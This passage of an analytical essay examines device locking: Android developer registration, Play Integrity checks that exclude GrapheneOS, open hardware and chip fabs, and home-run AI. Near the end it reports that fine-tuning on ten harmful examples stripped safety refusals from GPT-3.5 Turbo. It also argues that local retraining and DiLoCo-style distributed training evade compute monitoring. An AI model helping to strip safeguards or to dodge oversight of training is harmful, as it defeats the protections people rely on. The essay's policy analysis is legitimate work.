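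Frey did not explain the method, and readers can tell little from the multiple alone about the danger to any one owner. If one installation in 100,000 from Google Play were malicious, a rate 50 times higher would be one in 2,000. If the rate on Google Play were one in 1,000, the rate elsewhere would be one in 20. The category also combines F-Droid, which builds most of its apps from published code, with links in text messages from criminals posing as a bank.

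The figures suggest that sideloading is riskier on average. They don't show how much of the risk an identity check would remove, because a criminal can register with a stolen identity or pay somebody else to register. Frey wrote that a similar check on Google Play since 2023 had helped to stop repeat offenders, but gave no numbers. Fraud rates in the first four countries, before and after the change, would be better evidence. But they won't be very informative until the check covers direct downloads, since the September stage applied only to the stores.

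Banks and governments in the affected countries have reason to want the rule anyway. Frey reported that Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed it.

### F-Droid's objection

F-Droid distributes thousands of apps that volunteers wrote, and it cannot make those volunteers register. If F-Droid registered the apps itself, it would take control of app names that belong to the volunteers. Keep Android Open quotes F-Droid as calling the registration programme an "existential threat".

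The campaign also tells owners there will be "no opt-out", but the advanced flow lets them opt out. Its complaint that Google is changing phones people have already bought is stronger. The rule applies to versions as old as Android 7, which came out in 2016, and Google delivers it through an automatic update, much as Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation. A register of legal names is also a risk for anyone whose app might anger a government, because the government can demand the names from Google.

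F-Droid is still operating. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, describes a completely rewritten version of its store app. Google has published a guide for developers whose apps appear in open-source stores, and it should become clear over the next year how many of them register.

An owner who dislikes the rule can avoid it by installing a system that Google has not certified, such as GrapheneOS, but doing so exposes her to a different restriction.

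### A Dutch bank and an uncertified phone

Android apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check what they are running on. It replaced SafetyNet, which Google fully shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

The app of ASN Bank in the Netherlands seems to have started using such a check for one kind of payment. The anoni.net community's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects reports from users that, since an update in mid-October, the app has intermittently blocked Wero payments on GrapheneOS. Wero is due to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, by the end of 2027. The fuller Chinese version, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), explains Google's grades and the replies that customers received. Put together, a refused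 payment probably goes like this:

1. The customer opens the app on her GrapheneOS phone and sees her accounts as usual.
2. She tries to pay an online shop with Wero, and the app requests a verdict from Play Integrity.
3. Google returns a signed verdict. "Basic" integrity allows an uncertified device. "Device" integrity requires a certified one, and on Android 13 or later it also requires hardware proof that the bootloader is locked and the phone is running a certified manufacturer's system.
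4. GrapheneOS earns the basic grade but not the device grade, because Google has not certified it.
5. The app tells her that her phone or her copy of the app does not meet the bank's security requirements.

ASN has not published which grade it requires, and some GrapheneOS users made payments with the same version. The best clue is a report from one user of LineageOS, another uncertified system. That user's phone had the basic grade but not the device grade, and only Wero transfers failed.

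In replies that customers posted, the bank said alternative operating systems bypass or replace Android's built-in protections, so it could not guarantee safe payments on them. The European Payments Initiative, which runs Wero, said its reason was that Android's own hardware attestation can prove that a key was made in protected hardware but not that the app and the operating system are intact.

GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* contradicts this. It says that banks can use hardware attestation to verify the firmware, the operating system and the app, and can accept GrapheneOS by adding its public keys to their list of approved keys. GrapheneOS has the stronger argument, because an Android attestation certificate includes a fingerprint of the key used to verify the operating system and shows whether the bootloader is locked. The certificate also identifies the app, although that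 part is only as reliable as the operating system that supplies it. Users report making Wero payments on GrapheneOS with the Triodos and N26 apps. ASN's refusal therefore looks like a choice about which systems to support, and the bank says it is studying whether to support others.

Hardware attestation would not help the woman with the home-made kernel. A bank can support every GrapheneOS user by adding one key, but it will not review a system that one customer built for one printer. The allowlist would grow to include a few well-known alternatives but would still exclude owners who build their own systems.

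### How far exclusion has spread

Nobody has properly counted the services that reject uncertified phones. Volunteers keep a list of banking apps that work on GrapheneOS, but people are more likely to report an app that has just failed. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google Wallet's contactless payments don't work on GrapheneOS. Users in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America have substitutes, but those in North America, about 35% of users, have few. *Google's Play Integrity Is Locking Privacy-Focused Android Users Out of Cars* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Volkswagen's app for connected cars and some government identity apps also reject uncertified phones.

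Security is not always a convincing explanation for these refusals. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports GrapheneOS's complaint that the financial app Revolut blocks GrapheneOS users while still supporting Android 9, which dates from 2018. An old phone can run a certified system and still have known security holes because it no longer receives fixes. Revolut did not comment on the allegations, so only GrapheneOS's side of the dispute is public.

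Palladium failed because programs had to be rewritten for it, and Google has almost eliminated that work. The Android Developers Blog (2025) describes an "installer check" that Google Play adds to a company's app automatically. If someone obtains the app through another channel, the check prompts them to get it from Google Play. A company can now exclude people without knowing who they are, just by leaving a box ticked.

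PC games are beginning to check how players' machines are set up. Electronic Arts' *Battlefield 6*, released in October 2025, won't run unless secure boot is on. Activision's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released a month later, uses remote attestation to confirm the setting from outside the PC. Both companies want to stop cheating, and players who dislike the condition can play something else. But the games have given the owners of millions of home PCs a reason to have attestation working. In 2003, Unlimited Freedom suggested that attestation might never become popular.

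### Google's abandoned plan for the web

Websites have had no equivalent of Play Integrity, so someone running a home-made kernel can usually still use their bank's website. In 2023 engineers at Google proposed one, called Web Environment Integrity. A website would ask the browser for a statement about the device and its software, signed by a party the site trusted, such as Google Play on an Android phone. The engineers wanted to help sites recognise bots, cheats and fake ad clicks.

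The engineers saw that sites might exclude visitors without a token, so they suggested that browsers withhold it from a small, random share of visits. A site that turned away everyone without a token would then also lose some ordinary customers. This safeguard would have weakened the check for the sites that most wanted it, and the engineers had not committed to it. The makers of the Firefox, Brave and Vivaldi browsers opposed the proposal. In November 2023 Google dropped the proposal in favour of a narrower tool for web pages inside Android apps.

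In this case, a revolt came within weeks, mostly from programmers and rival browser makers, although Walker had doubted that users would revolt against such controls. It succeeded partly because the web has no single owner and a website that rejected Firefox would lose customers. Android apps have one dominant supplier of checks, and complaints about Play Integrity have changed much less. Banks can also avoid the web's openness by moving functions into their apps. If customers must approve each payment in an app, it helps them little that the bank's website accepts their laptops.

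### ICEBlock

A company that controls which apps people can install can also block an app at a government's request. Joshua Aaron's iPhone app ICEBlock let people report sightings of US immigration agents and alerted other users within five miles. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove it from the App Store. Apple did so the same day, citing information from law enforcement about risks to officers.

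No court had ordered the removal, and Congress had not banned such apps. Existing copies kept working, but ordinary iPhone owners in the United States had no way to install the app outside the App Store. Google removed a similar app, Red Dot, from its store, but Android owners could still look for it elsewhere.

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025, arguing that they had violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not pressure private companies into suppressing speech for them. Apple may still remove an app for its own reasons, so a developer must prove that it acted under government pressure. Apple's control over its app store has also served other governments. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017, and in 2019 it removed a map that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police.

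These cases support Walker's view that marketing and mandate can work together. Apple built the lock for commercial reasons, and officials then needed only to persuade one company. On a PC they would have had to find every website that offered the program.

### Laws and courts that open devices

Several governments have pushed manufacturers to open their devices. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple since March 2024 to let iPhone owners in the bloc install apps from rival stores. Apple must still check and sign each app, a process it calls notarisation, so it can block apps even in those stores. In 2025 it withdrew this approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app in a rival store, citing sanctions rules.

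American courts have opened the stores further in cases brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. In April 2025 a judge found Apple in contempt of an earlier order and barred it from charging commission on purchases customers make through links to outside websites. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but allowed Apple to seek some payment. In Epic's case against Google, a jury found in 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and the judge ordered it to carry rival stores inside Google Play. The appeals court upheld the order in July 2025, and Epic and Google then proposed a settlement with different terms.

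Repair laws deal with locks on parts. A phone can check a replacement screen's serial number against the maker's records and disable some functions if the two don't match, even when the screen came from an identical phone. Oregon banned this practice in 2024 for many new devices. EU rules in force since June 2025 require makers of phones and tablets to supply spare parts and to provide system updates for at least five years.

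None of these measures gives owners a right to replace the operating system. Governments have mainly acted for repairers and for businesses that want to reach customers through a locked device. Epic and the rival stores have money at stake and can pay lawyers, while people who compile their own kernels are few and have no comparable sponsor. An open app store would still have helped with ICEBlock if its apps had not needed Apple's approval.

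### Dearer PCs and rejected phones

PCs became more expensive in 2026 because makers of memory chips moved production towards AI data centres, not because of locks. Micron, one of the three largest makers, decided to stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. In February 2026 the research company Gartner forecast that memory and solid-state drives would cost 130% more by the end of the year. It expected this to raise PC prices by 17%, which would add about $100 to a $600 laptop, and to cut shipments by 10.4% from the 2025 total of more than 270 million.

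PCs are still not scarce, with a market of about 240 million a year. Gartner expected phones, most of which are locked, to cost 13% more, so the memory shortage raised the price of both locked and open devices. Prices rose more for small hobbyist computers, because memory makes up more of their cost. The 16-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5 went from $120 to $205 between late 2025 and February 2026. Second-hand buyers fared better, because Microsoft ended general support for Windows 10 in October 2025 and many of the PCs that cannot run Windows 11 can run Linux.

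The phone market is almost the reverse. Manufacturers ship more than four phones for every PC. A Pixel costs the same whether its owner keeps Google's system or installs GrapheneOS, so buyers can't tell from the price that some apps will refuse to run on GrapheneOS.

Phones that accept other operating systems may soon become scarce too. GrapheneOS supports only Google's Pixel phones, and *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the project expects Google to start locking their bootloaders. Google has announced no such plan, and GrapheneOS is in open conflict with the company. Motorola said in March 2026 that it would work with GrapheneOS on future phones, so a second company may sell phones that support the system. Each bank will still decide whether to let its app run on them.

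## Can open hardware replace locked chips?

Anyone who runs GrapheneOS or a custom kernel depends on manufacturers that could lock their next model. Open hardware, whose designs are published, might remove that dependence. But a computer has several layers, and a company can publish some and keep others secret, so a machine sold as open may be open in only one or two of them.

### Four meanings of "open"

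A processor's instruction set is the list of commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers. Intel and Arm own theirs, so other companies need permission to make compatible processors. RISC-V, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2010, is free for anyone to use. IBM's Power instruction set, which the OpenPOWER Foundation now manages, is also free.

The chip design is the arrangement of circuits that carries out those commands. Firmware is the software that starts the chip and performs the first check in secure boot. Manufacture, done in a fab, turns the design into a physical chip.

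Anyone can design a RISC-V processor without permission, but the designer can keep the circuits secret and lock the firmware. Nvidia's graphics chips contain RISC-V controllers that run firmware signed by Nvidia. The Chinese company Espressif sells a cheap RISC-V chip called the ESP32-C3. A manufacturer that builds one into a product can permanently burn the hash of its own key into the chip, which will then start only firmware signed with that key. Publishing the circuits doesn't prevent locking either. The OpenTitan project has published the design of a security chip, and a phone maker could use it to hold keys that the phone's owner can't replace.

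An open instruction set mainly gives freedom to chip designers. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang gives an example in *Baochip-1x*, a post on his blog, bunniestudios. Standard Linux needs a memory management unit, which keeps each program in its own area of memory. Huang says Arm kept this unit out of its cheapest range of processors to protect the prices of its more expensive ones. He put one in a cheap chip by using RISC-V, an open instruction set with no owner who could object.

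### Machines on sale in 2026

Raptor Computing Systems, a small American company, sells the most open PCs of any real power. Its Blackbird and the larger Talos II use IBM's POWER9 processor, and Raptor publishes the code for secure boot so that owners can change it and decide what it accepts. Raptor's *Introducing Blackbird* lists a complete desktop at $6,544.99 and a motherboard with a four-core processor at $3,409.99. Both were available only by special order in 2026. *Basic Talos™ II Bundle (Single CPU)* describes the larger machine as in full production, but *Talos™ II Mainboard (Board Only)* lists one configuration of its motherboard at $4,980.88.

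IBM launched the POWER9 in 2017 on a 14-nanometre process. The number once measured a physical feature of the chip and is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same space. The best PC processors of 2026 are made on processes labelled 3 nanometres or less.

Holwerda (2021), in *Blackbird Secure Desktop*, found the Blackbird as easy to put together as any other PC. The review also called it entirely open, from the instruction set to the applications, which is a slight overstatement because the review machine's AMD graphics card and Samsung solid-state drive run closed firmware and IBM has not published the POWER9's circuits. Raptor did not build PCs around the POWER9's successor, POWER10, because it needed closed firmware, even though its instruction set was just as free.

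RISC-V computers are usually much cheaper, but slower. SpacemiT, a Chinese company, launched the K3, one of the fastest RISC-V chips, in May 2026. CNX Software's *SpacemiT K3 16-core RISC-V SoC system information and early benchmarks* (2026) compared an early sample with the Raspberry Pi 5, which has an Arm processor. One K3 core was 13% slower at compressing files and 36% slower at encryption. Using eight cores, the K3 slightly beat the RK3588, a popular Arm chip from the Chinese company Rockchip. The K3 sample had no working 3D graphics. SpacemiT had shipped only about 150,000 of its previous chip, and such small volumes keep prices up. Optimized by Otto's *SpacemiT K3 is a compelling RISC-V AI CPU, but difficult to buy* judged the K3 quite capable but hard to find.

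Laptops are further behind. Jeff Geerling's *The DC-ROMA II is the fastest RISC-V laptop and is odd* reports that the machine used about 25 watts when idle, compared with 2 to 10 watts for other modern laptops. Its battery lasted two to three hours at most, and it played video smoothly only at lower resolutions.

The gap may narrow. According to Phoronix's *RISC-V CPU Performance Up 8x In Five Years* (2026), the K3 is eight times as fast as a leading RISC-V board from five years earlier. That is a doubling every 20 months, although some of the gain comes from more cores.

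Some open laptops contain closed chips. Sharma reports in *Modular open-source laptop with mechanical keyboard and swappable CPU starts shipping* that the German company MNT Research has begun delivering the Reform Next, an open-hardware laptop. Its processor module uses the RK3588, a chip whose circuits Rockchip keeps secret. The owner can replace the module if a better one comes along. The first batch for the crowdfunding site Crowd Supply was 16 laptops, with 25 more due the same month.

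### Small runs and home-made chips

Huang's own chip, the Baochip-1x, is far more open than any of these, and far less powerful. It has a 350-megahertz RISC-V processor and two megabytes of working memory, enough for a password keeper or a small controller but not for a desktop. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates contract chipmaking, produces it on a 22-nanometre process. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) prices a board with the chip at $9.50, and found that no other popular board of this kind had a chip with a published design. Huang has published the design of every part that computes anything. He compares the closed parts, which include the USB connection, the voltage regulators and the internal data bus, to wires because data should come out of them unchanged.

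One person can't normally afford to have a chip like this made. A fab prints circuits through a set of patterned plates called masks, and a set for a fairly modern process is very expensive. Huang got round the cost by sharing a chip with Crossbar, a company that was designing a security chip and wanted advice on publishing its design. He agreed to help if he could add a processor in some unused space and sell that version under his own brand. Memory and connections fill most of such a chip, and what he added needed only a couple of per cent of the space. Each finished chip can run as Crossbar's product or as his, depending on which processor is switched on. He expects it to take more than a decade before anyone can sell competitive chips that are open from the fab upwards.

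Tiny Tapeout splits the cost of making a chip among hundreds of people by putting all their small designs on the same one. Each participant can buy a copy and switch on any of the designs. A place costs a few hundred dollars at most. The project has mostly used a 130-nanometre process from the American company SkyWater, which published its manufacturing rules in 2020 with Google's help, so designers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement. Intel was making PC processors at 130 nanometres in 2002, but one Tiny Tapeout tile holds only about a thousand logic gates. Michael Bell fitted a 32-bit RISC-V processor into a few tiles by making it handle four bits at a time. The project temporarily lost access to the factory in 2025, when the company that arranged the production runs shut down.

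As a teenager in New Jersey, Sam Zeloof bought and repaired old laboratory equipment and began making chips in his parents' garage. He finished his first in 2018 and a better one in 2021.

| Chip | Year | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's Z1 | 2018 | 6 |
| Zeloof's Z2 | 2021 | 100 |
| Intel 4004, the first processor sold on a single chip | 1971 | about 2,300 |
| Intel 80386, on which Linus Torvalds wrote Linux | 1985 | 275,000 |
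| Apple M1 | 2020 | 16 billion |

Zeloof would have to double the Z2's transistor count more than 11 times to match the 80386 and 27 times to match the M1. The Z2 was also a grid of test transistors rather than a processor. He later co-founded Atomic Semi, a company that aims to build small, fast fabs. For now, home chipmaking shows that a government could not wipe out the skill of making simple circuits, but those circuits are too simple to run a web browser.

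### Published designs and actual silicon

A published design doesn't prove that the chip in a computer matches it. In bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, Huang concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning he had no reason to trust either. He learned this partly by building Novena, a laptop with open circuit boards. He found that no modern computer could start without first running several pieces of closed firmware.

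Software users can solve this problem by comparing the hash of their copy with the hash of a version whose source code experts have checked. Nobody has invented an equivalent check for hardware. Someone could alter the chip at the fab, in a warehouse or at customs. An attacker could also buy a computer, tamper with it and return it to the shop for the next customer. An electron microscope can show individual transistors, but the examiner has to strip away the layers above them, which destroys the chip. Specialised X-ray imaging can show them without damage, but it requires a machine the size of a building.

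An owner can find out whether her chip is locked by trying to start her own kernel on it, but looking for hidden functions, such as a circuit that copies her keys, requires a microscope. The difficulty of verifying a chip is therefore a much more serious problem for someone who fears secret surveillance than for someone who only wants to run unapproved programs.

Huang's first answer was to make the computer simpler and build it around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange by loading a file. The owner can compile the processor's design and place its parts at random, so an attacker who tampered with a few spots on the FPGA at the factory could not predict which parts of the processor would end up there. The resulting device, Precursor, costs about $600, while the Baochip board costs about $9. Buyers of the Baochip board give up the protection of compiling the processor themselves,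 according to Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0 Introducing Baochip-1x Support*.

The Baochip relies on inspection instead. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, described a way to look inside a chip that is already attached to a circuit board:

1. Choose a chip whose package leaves the back of the silicon bare, as many phone chips do.
2. Remove the filter that keeps infrared light out of an ordinary digital camera, and attach the camera to a microscope lens.
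3. Shine infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,070 nanometres at the chip. Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets much of this through. The light reflects off the metal closest to the transistors and returns to the camera.
4. Take a long exposure. At 1,000 nanometres the sensor has about a tenth of its best sensitivity and the silicon passes about a tenth of the light, so the image is roughly 100 times fainter than a normal photograph.
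5. Compare the picture with the published design.

The method shows large structures well enough for an inspector to count the blocks of memory and measure each to within a few rows or columns. Huang explains on bunniestudios that software can't find a hidden memory by trying every address, but even a basic home set-up would show it.

Single logic gates are too small to see in Huang's pictures. In one of them, each pixel covered 1.67 thousandths of a millimetre, and a gate made with a 28-nanometre process is less than half that height. Researchers have also shown that an attacker could sabotage a transistor by changing only the impurities in the silicon, a change that neither infrared light nor an electron microscope would reveal. Huang therefore wants chips to test their own logic as well, with tests so complicated that any circuit built to fake the answers would be large enough to photograph.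 He presents this as a direction for research and has not demonstrated the whole combination of imaging and self-testing.

### A handful of factories

Even the most open of these chips come from somebody else's fab, apart from Zeloof's:

| Hardware | Instruction set | Chip design | Start-up firmware | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Windows laptop | Closed | Closed | Mostly closed | Intel or TSMC |
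| RISC-V controller in an Nvidia graphics chip | Open | Closed | Signed by Nvidia | Mostly TSMC |
| Raptor's Blackbird | Open | Closed | Open | GlobalFoundries |
| Baochip-1x | Open | Mostly open | Open | TSMC |
| Tiny Tapeout | Each designer chooses | Open | Each designer chooses | Mostly SkyWater |

Open hardware is vulnerable to governments because its chips still have to be made in fabs. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that states could control the progress of computing by regulating fabs. Gwern was writing about ways to delay brain emulation, but a government that wanted locked chips could impose the locks through the same few factories.

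A chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $3 billion in 2007, and Gwern cites an estimate of more than $32 billion for TSMC's planned 1-nanometre process. Each factory has to sell an enormous number of chips to recover that cost, so there are few of them. Gwern cites a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers making chips at 130 nanometres but only five at 22 or 20.

Chipmaking has since become more concentrated. TrendForce, a market research company, estimated that TSMC took about 71% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Samsung took about 7%, and SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, about 5%. As of 2025, TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

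Nobody could easily hide such a factory. Gwern describes buildings that draw around 60 megawatts of power, contain 40 miles of pipes for purified water and need some of the world's largest cranes to construct. Fabs are also easily disrupted. In 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab dropped for about 0.07 seconds, and the plant needed two days to recover, which reduced the world's supply that quarter by about 7.5%. A secret fab would have to do everything the open ones do without their suppliers. Counterfeiters get their chips from legitimate factories that run extra shifts or have the protection of local officials, not from secret fabs.

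Governments have already used this power. In 2020 the United States changed its export rules so that TSMC could no longer make Huawei's chips, although neither company is American. American pressure also led the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

Controlling what a fab makes is harder than finding the fab. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a part matching one it had made for Sophgo turned up inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. To enforce a rule against unlocked processors, inspectors would have to know the customer and also search each design for processors that could run unapproved programs. Huang's processors took up a couple of per cent of a chip meant for something else. FPGAs would be another problem, because buyers can configure them as processors after the sale. A government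 could restrict FPGAs too, but factories, telephone networks and laboratories use them.

### Old processes, slower progress and old machines

A useful computer doesn't need a chip from the newest fab. The Raspberry Pi 4, released in 2019, runs Linux, a browser and an office suite on a 28-nanometre processor, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States can all manufacture at about that level. A government would therefore have many more fabs to supervise, in countries that often disagree. But these fabs are still large, visible factories. The plant that TSMC and three European partners are building in Dresden, for processes from 28 to 12 nanometres, will cost more than €10 billion.

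Huang also expected small makers to gain an advantage over time. In bunniestudios' *Why the Best Days of Open Hardware are Yet to Come*, a 2011 talk, he compared two ways to get a faster product. A small company improves its design each year by 75% of the original performance, while a rival leaves its design unchanged and waits for better chips.

| Time between doublings of chip performance | Small company after two years | Rival after two years | When the rival catches up |
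|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | About 2 years |
| 36 months | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | Between 8 and 9 years |

When chips double in performance every 18 months, a small company that spends two years improving a product gains nothing over a rival that waits for faster chips. If doubling takes 36 months, the company has years to sell its better product. Huang predicted that as progress slowed, people would keep and repair their computers, hand down "heirloom laptops" and demand the schematics that manufacturers used to supply, such as the full one in the Apple II's manual.

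He made the case again in a 2015 magazine article. Metro (2015) doubted the premise in *The Death of Moore's Law Will Spur Innovation*, a mailing-list post named after the article. Metro accepted the physics but thought wealthy companies would find other ways to make chips better. Both were partly right. Ordinary laptops now improve slowly enough for many people to keep one for eight or ten years. Meanwhile, the big companies have put their money into graphics chips, AI chips and ways of stacking several pieces of silicon, and small makers have little hope of following them.

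Existing computers would also outlast any ban on new ones. Well over a billion PCs are in use. If a tenth of the remaining machines failed each year, about 35% would still work after ten years and 12%, or more than 100 million, after twenty. But they would need spare parts, which also come from concentrated industries. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a quarter of the world's hard-drive production, and the cost of a gigabyte took about two years to return to its earlier level, according to figures Gwern quotes from the storage company Backblaze. Old machines would also have to run software written for faster ones.

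### Chinese chips

In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone whose processor the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, without ASML's best machines. Gwern's remark that all the leading fabs seemed to be in countries allied with the United States is therefore no longer quite true. SMIC remains well behind TSMC, but 7 nanometres is more than enough for a good laptop. China also has a strong reason to use RISC-V, because no foreign company can withdraw the licence. 东方财富网's *第六届RISC-V中国峰会* (2026) reports that the head of RISC-V International told a conference in Shenzhen in October 2026 that high-performance RISC-V processors were arriving that year. It also lists new chips from six Chinese developers. These chips follow a common standard called RVA23, so one version of Linux or Android can run on all of them.

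This makes a worldwide ban on unlocked processors much less likely, because China and the United States would both have to support it. It gives owners in either country less protection, because American customs officers could stop Chinese boards at the border and Chinese fabs would obey an order from their government. Chinese manufacturers don't favour open devices by habit, either. Huawei stopped giving customers the codes to unlock its phones' bootloaders in 2018.

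### Scarcity, prohibition and exclusion

Open hardware offers the most protection against scarcity. If the large manufacturers locked all their PCs for commercial reasons, another company could still have a commercial fab make chips that use a free instruction set, and sell unlocked machines built with them. It would need no permission from Intel, Arm or Microsoft. At present those machines would be about as fast as a Raspberry Pi, or would cost as much as Raptor's. Buyers who wanted the speed of a new laptop would still be worse off, though the shortage would probably ease as more of them moved to open machines and production grew.

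Open hardware offers much less protection against a government ban on unlocked machines, because a government can give orders to fabs, importers and shops. People determined enough to break the law would still have unlocked machines, using old computers, FPGAs and foreign chips. Open designs would help them, but wouldn't make such machines legal to sell or easy to buy.

Open hardware does nothing to prevent exclusion and may make it worse. A processor that a customer designed herself has no certified key, so it can't pass a bank's attestation check. Huang reports that assessors may give a chip a lower score in formal security tests if its published design makes flaws easier to find, and that banks and governments use those scores to choose chips. The woman with the home-made kernel could inspect every block of memory on an open processor and satisfy herself that nobody had tampered with it,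 but the bank would have to take her word for it.

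## What this means for AI that runs on personal machines

People can already download capable AI models and run them on a gaming PC. They can't train such models alone, but groups have begun to train smaller ones together over the internet. Both developments weaken the case for controlling only the chips in data centres.

### What a home computer can run

A computer running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has to hold those parameters in memory. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes. Home users often compress it to four bits, or half a byte, which loses a little accuracy and saves three-quarters of the space. At four bits, a model with 31 billion parameters takes up about 15.5 gigabytes, plus a few more for the text it is processing.

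Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that follows open models, reported in May that Google's Gemma 4 31B needed about 20 gigabytes in this form. On a gaming card with 24 gigabytes, it wrote more than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, several times faster than most people read. The model scored 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school pupils.

| Home hardware | A model it can hold | Memory needed at four bits |
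|---|---|---|
| Phone or Raspberry Pi | Gemma 4 E2B | About 1.5 GB |
| Gaming card with 24 GB | Gemma 4 31B | About 20 GB |
| Desktop with 128 GB | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | About 65 GB |
| Several linked machines | Moonshot's Kimi K2 | At least 500 GB |

The newsletter post *The Hardware Stood Still* says a single home machine can have at most 128 gigabytes of memory and describes hobbyists linking several machines to get more, although Apple sold a desktop with 512 gigabytes in 2025 for about $9,500. The best open models are too big for one gaming graphics card. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

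Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that match the best ones from six to twelve months earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions in December 2024. By July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which fits on one card, had scored 74%. Developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the gap may be longer in real work. Epoch AI later estimated that open models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

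In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) was less optimistic about single cards, forecasting that it would take roughly 18 months for a 32-gigabyte card to run a model as good as GLM 5.2, then among the largest open models. If GLM 5.2 was itself about four months behind the closed models, models on home cards would be nearly two years behind them. For difficult work, this estimate is probably more accurate than the benchmark figure.

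### How fast it runs

A model usually has to read all its parameters from memory to write each token. When it is answering one person, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so its speed has a simple upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory in a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card can read 1,792 gigabytes a second. With Gemma 4 31B, it has to read 15.5 gigabytes for each token, so it can write at most 1,792 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 116 tokens a second. Some larger models are faster than their size suggests because they use only a few groups of parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5.1 billion of them, or 2.55 gigabytes, for each token.

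| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Limit with Gemma 4 31B | Limit with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 116 tokens/s | Does not fit |
| Framework Desktop with AMD's AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 17 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
| Raptor's Blackbird board | Up to 256 GB | 43 GB/s | 3 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s |

Real speeds are lower than these limits. An RTX 4090, a common card with 24 gigabytes, has a limit of 65 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B, about twice the speed that Intelligibberish reported for a card with that much memory. The Blackbird's processor might also be too slow at arithmetic to reach its limit. Its owner could add a graphics card, but that would add closed firmware. Even without one, the Blackbird could write a 500-word answer (about 700 tokens) in four or five minutes. The most open PC on sale can therefore run a good model, but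 slowly.

### Training on one machine

Training a large model from scratch is far beyond what a single owner can do. An RTX 5090 gaming card can do about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At the usual 40% of that speed, it does 8 × 10¹³. The card would need about four years to reach 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft treaty would begin to monitor training, and 400 years to reach 10²⁴, where the treaty would ban it. Sixteen H100s at the same efficiency would reach the first threshold in 18 days and the second in five years. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, which would take the gaming card around 120 years.

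Changing a finished model takes much less computation. Training takes roughly six FLOP for each parameter and each token of text. Training Gemma 4 31B on ten million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, therefore takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the card can do in six and a half hours. To save memory, the owner can leave the compressed parameters unchanged and train a small add-on.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They had to use OpenAI's own service, which OpenAI could monitor, but nobody can monitor someone in that way when they retrain a downloaded model on their own computer.

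### Training across the internet

By these figures, 80 gaming cards have the computing capacity of 16 H100s, the most the treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. An inspector might notice 80 cards in one building but miss them if they were spread across 80 homes.

Slow connections used to make such a group useless. Machines that train together normally share their changes after every step, and home connections upload only about 60 million bits a second. At that rate, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates, a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo:

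1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone on different text, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each sends the others the total change in its parameters. Later versions compress every number from 32 bits to four or eight.
4. The machines combine the changes, update their copies and begin again.

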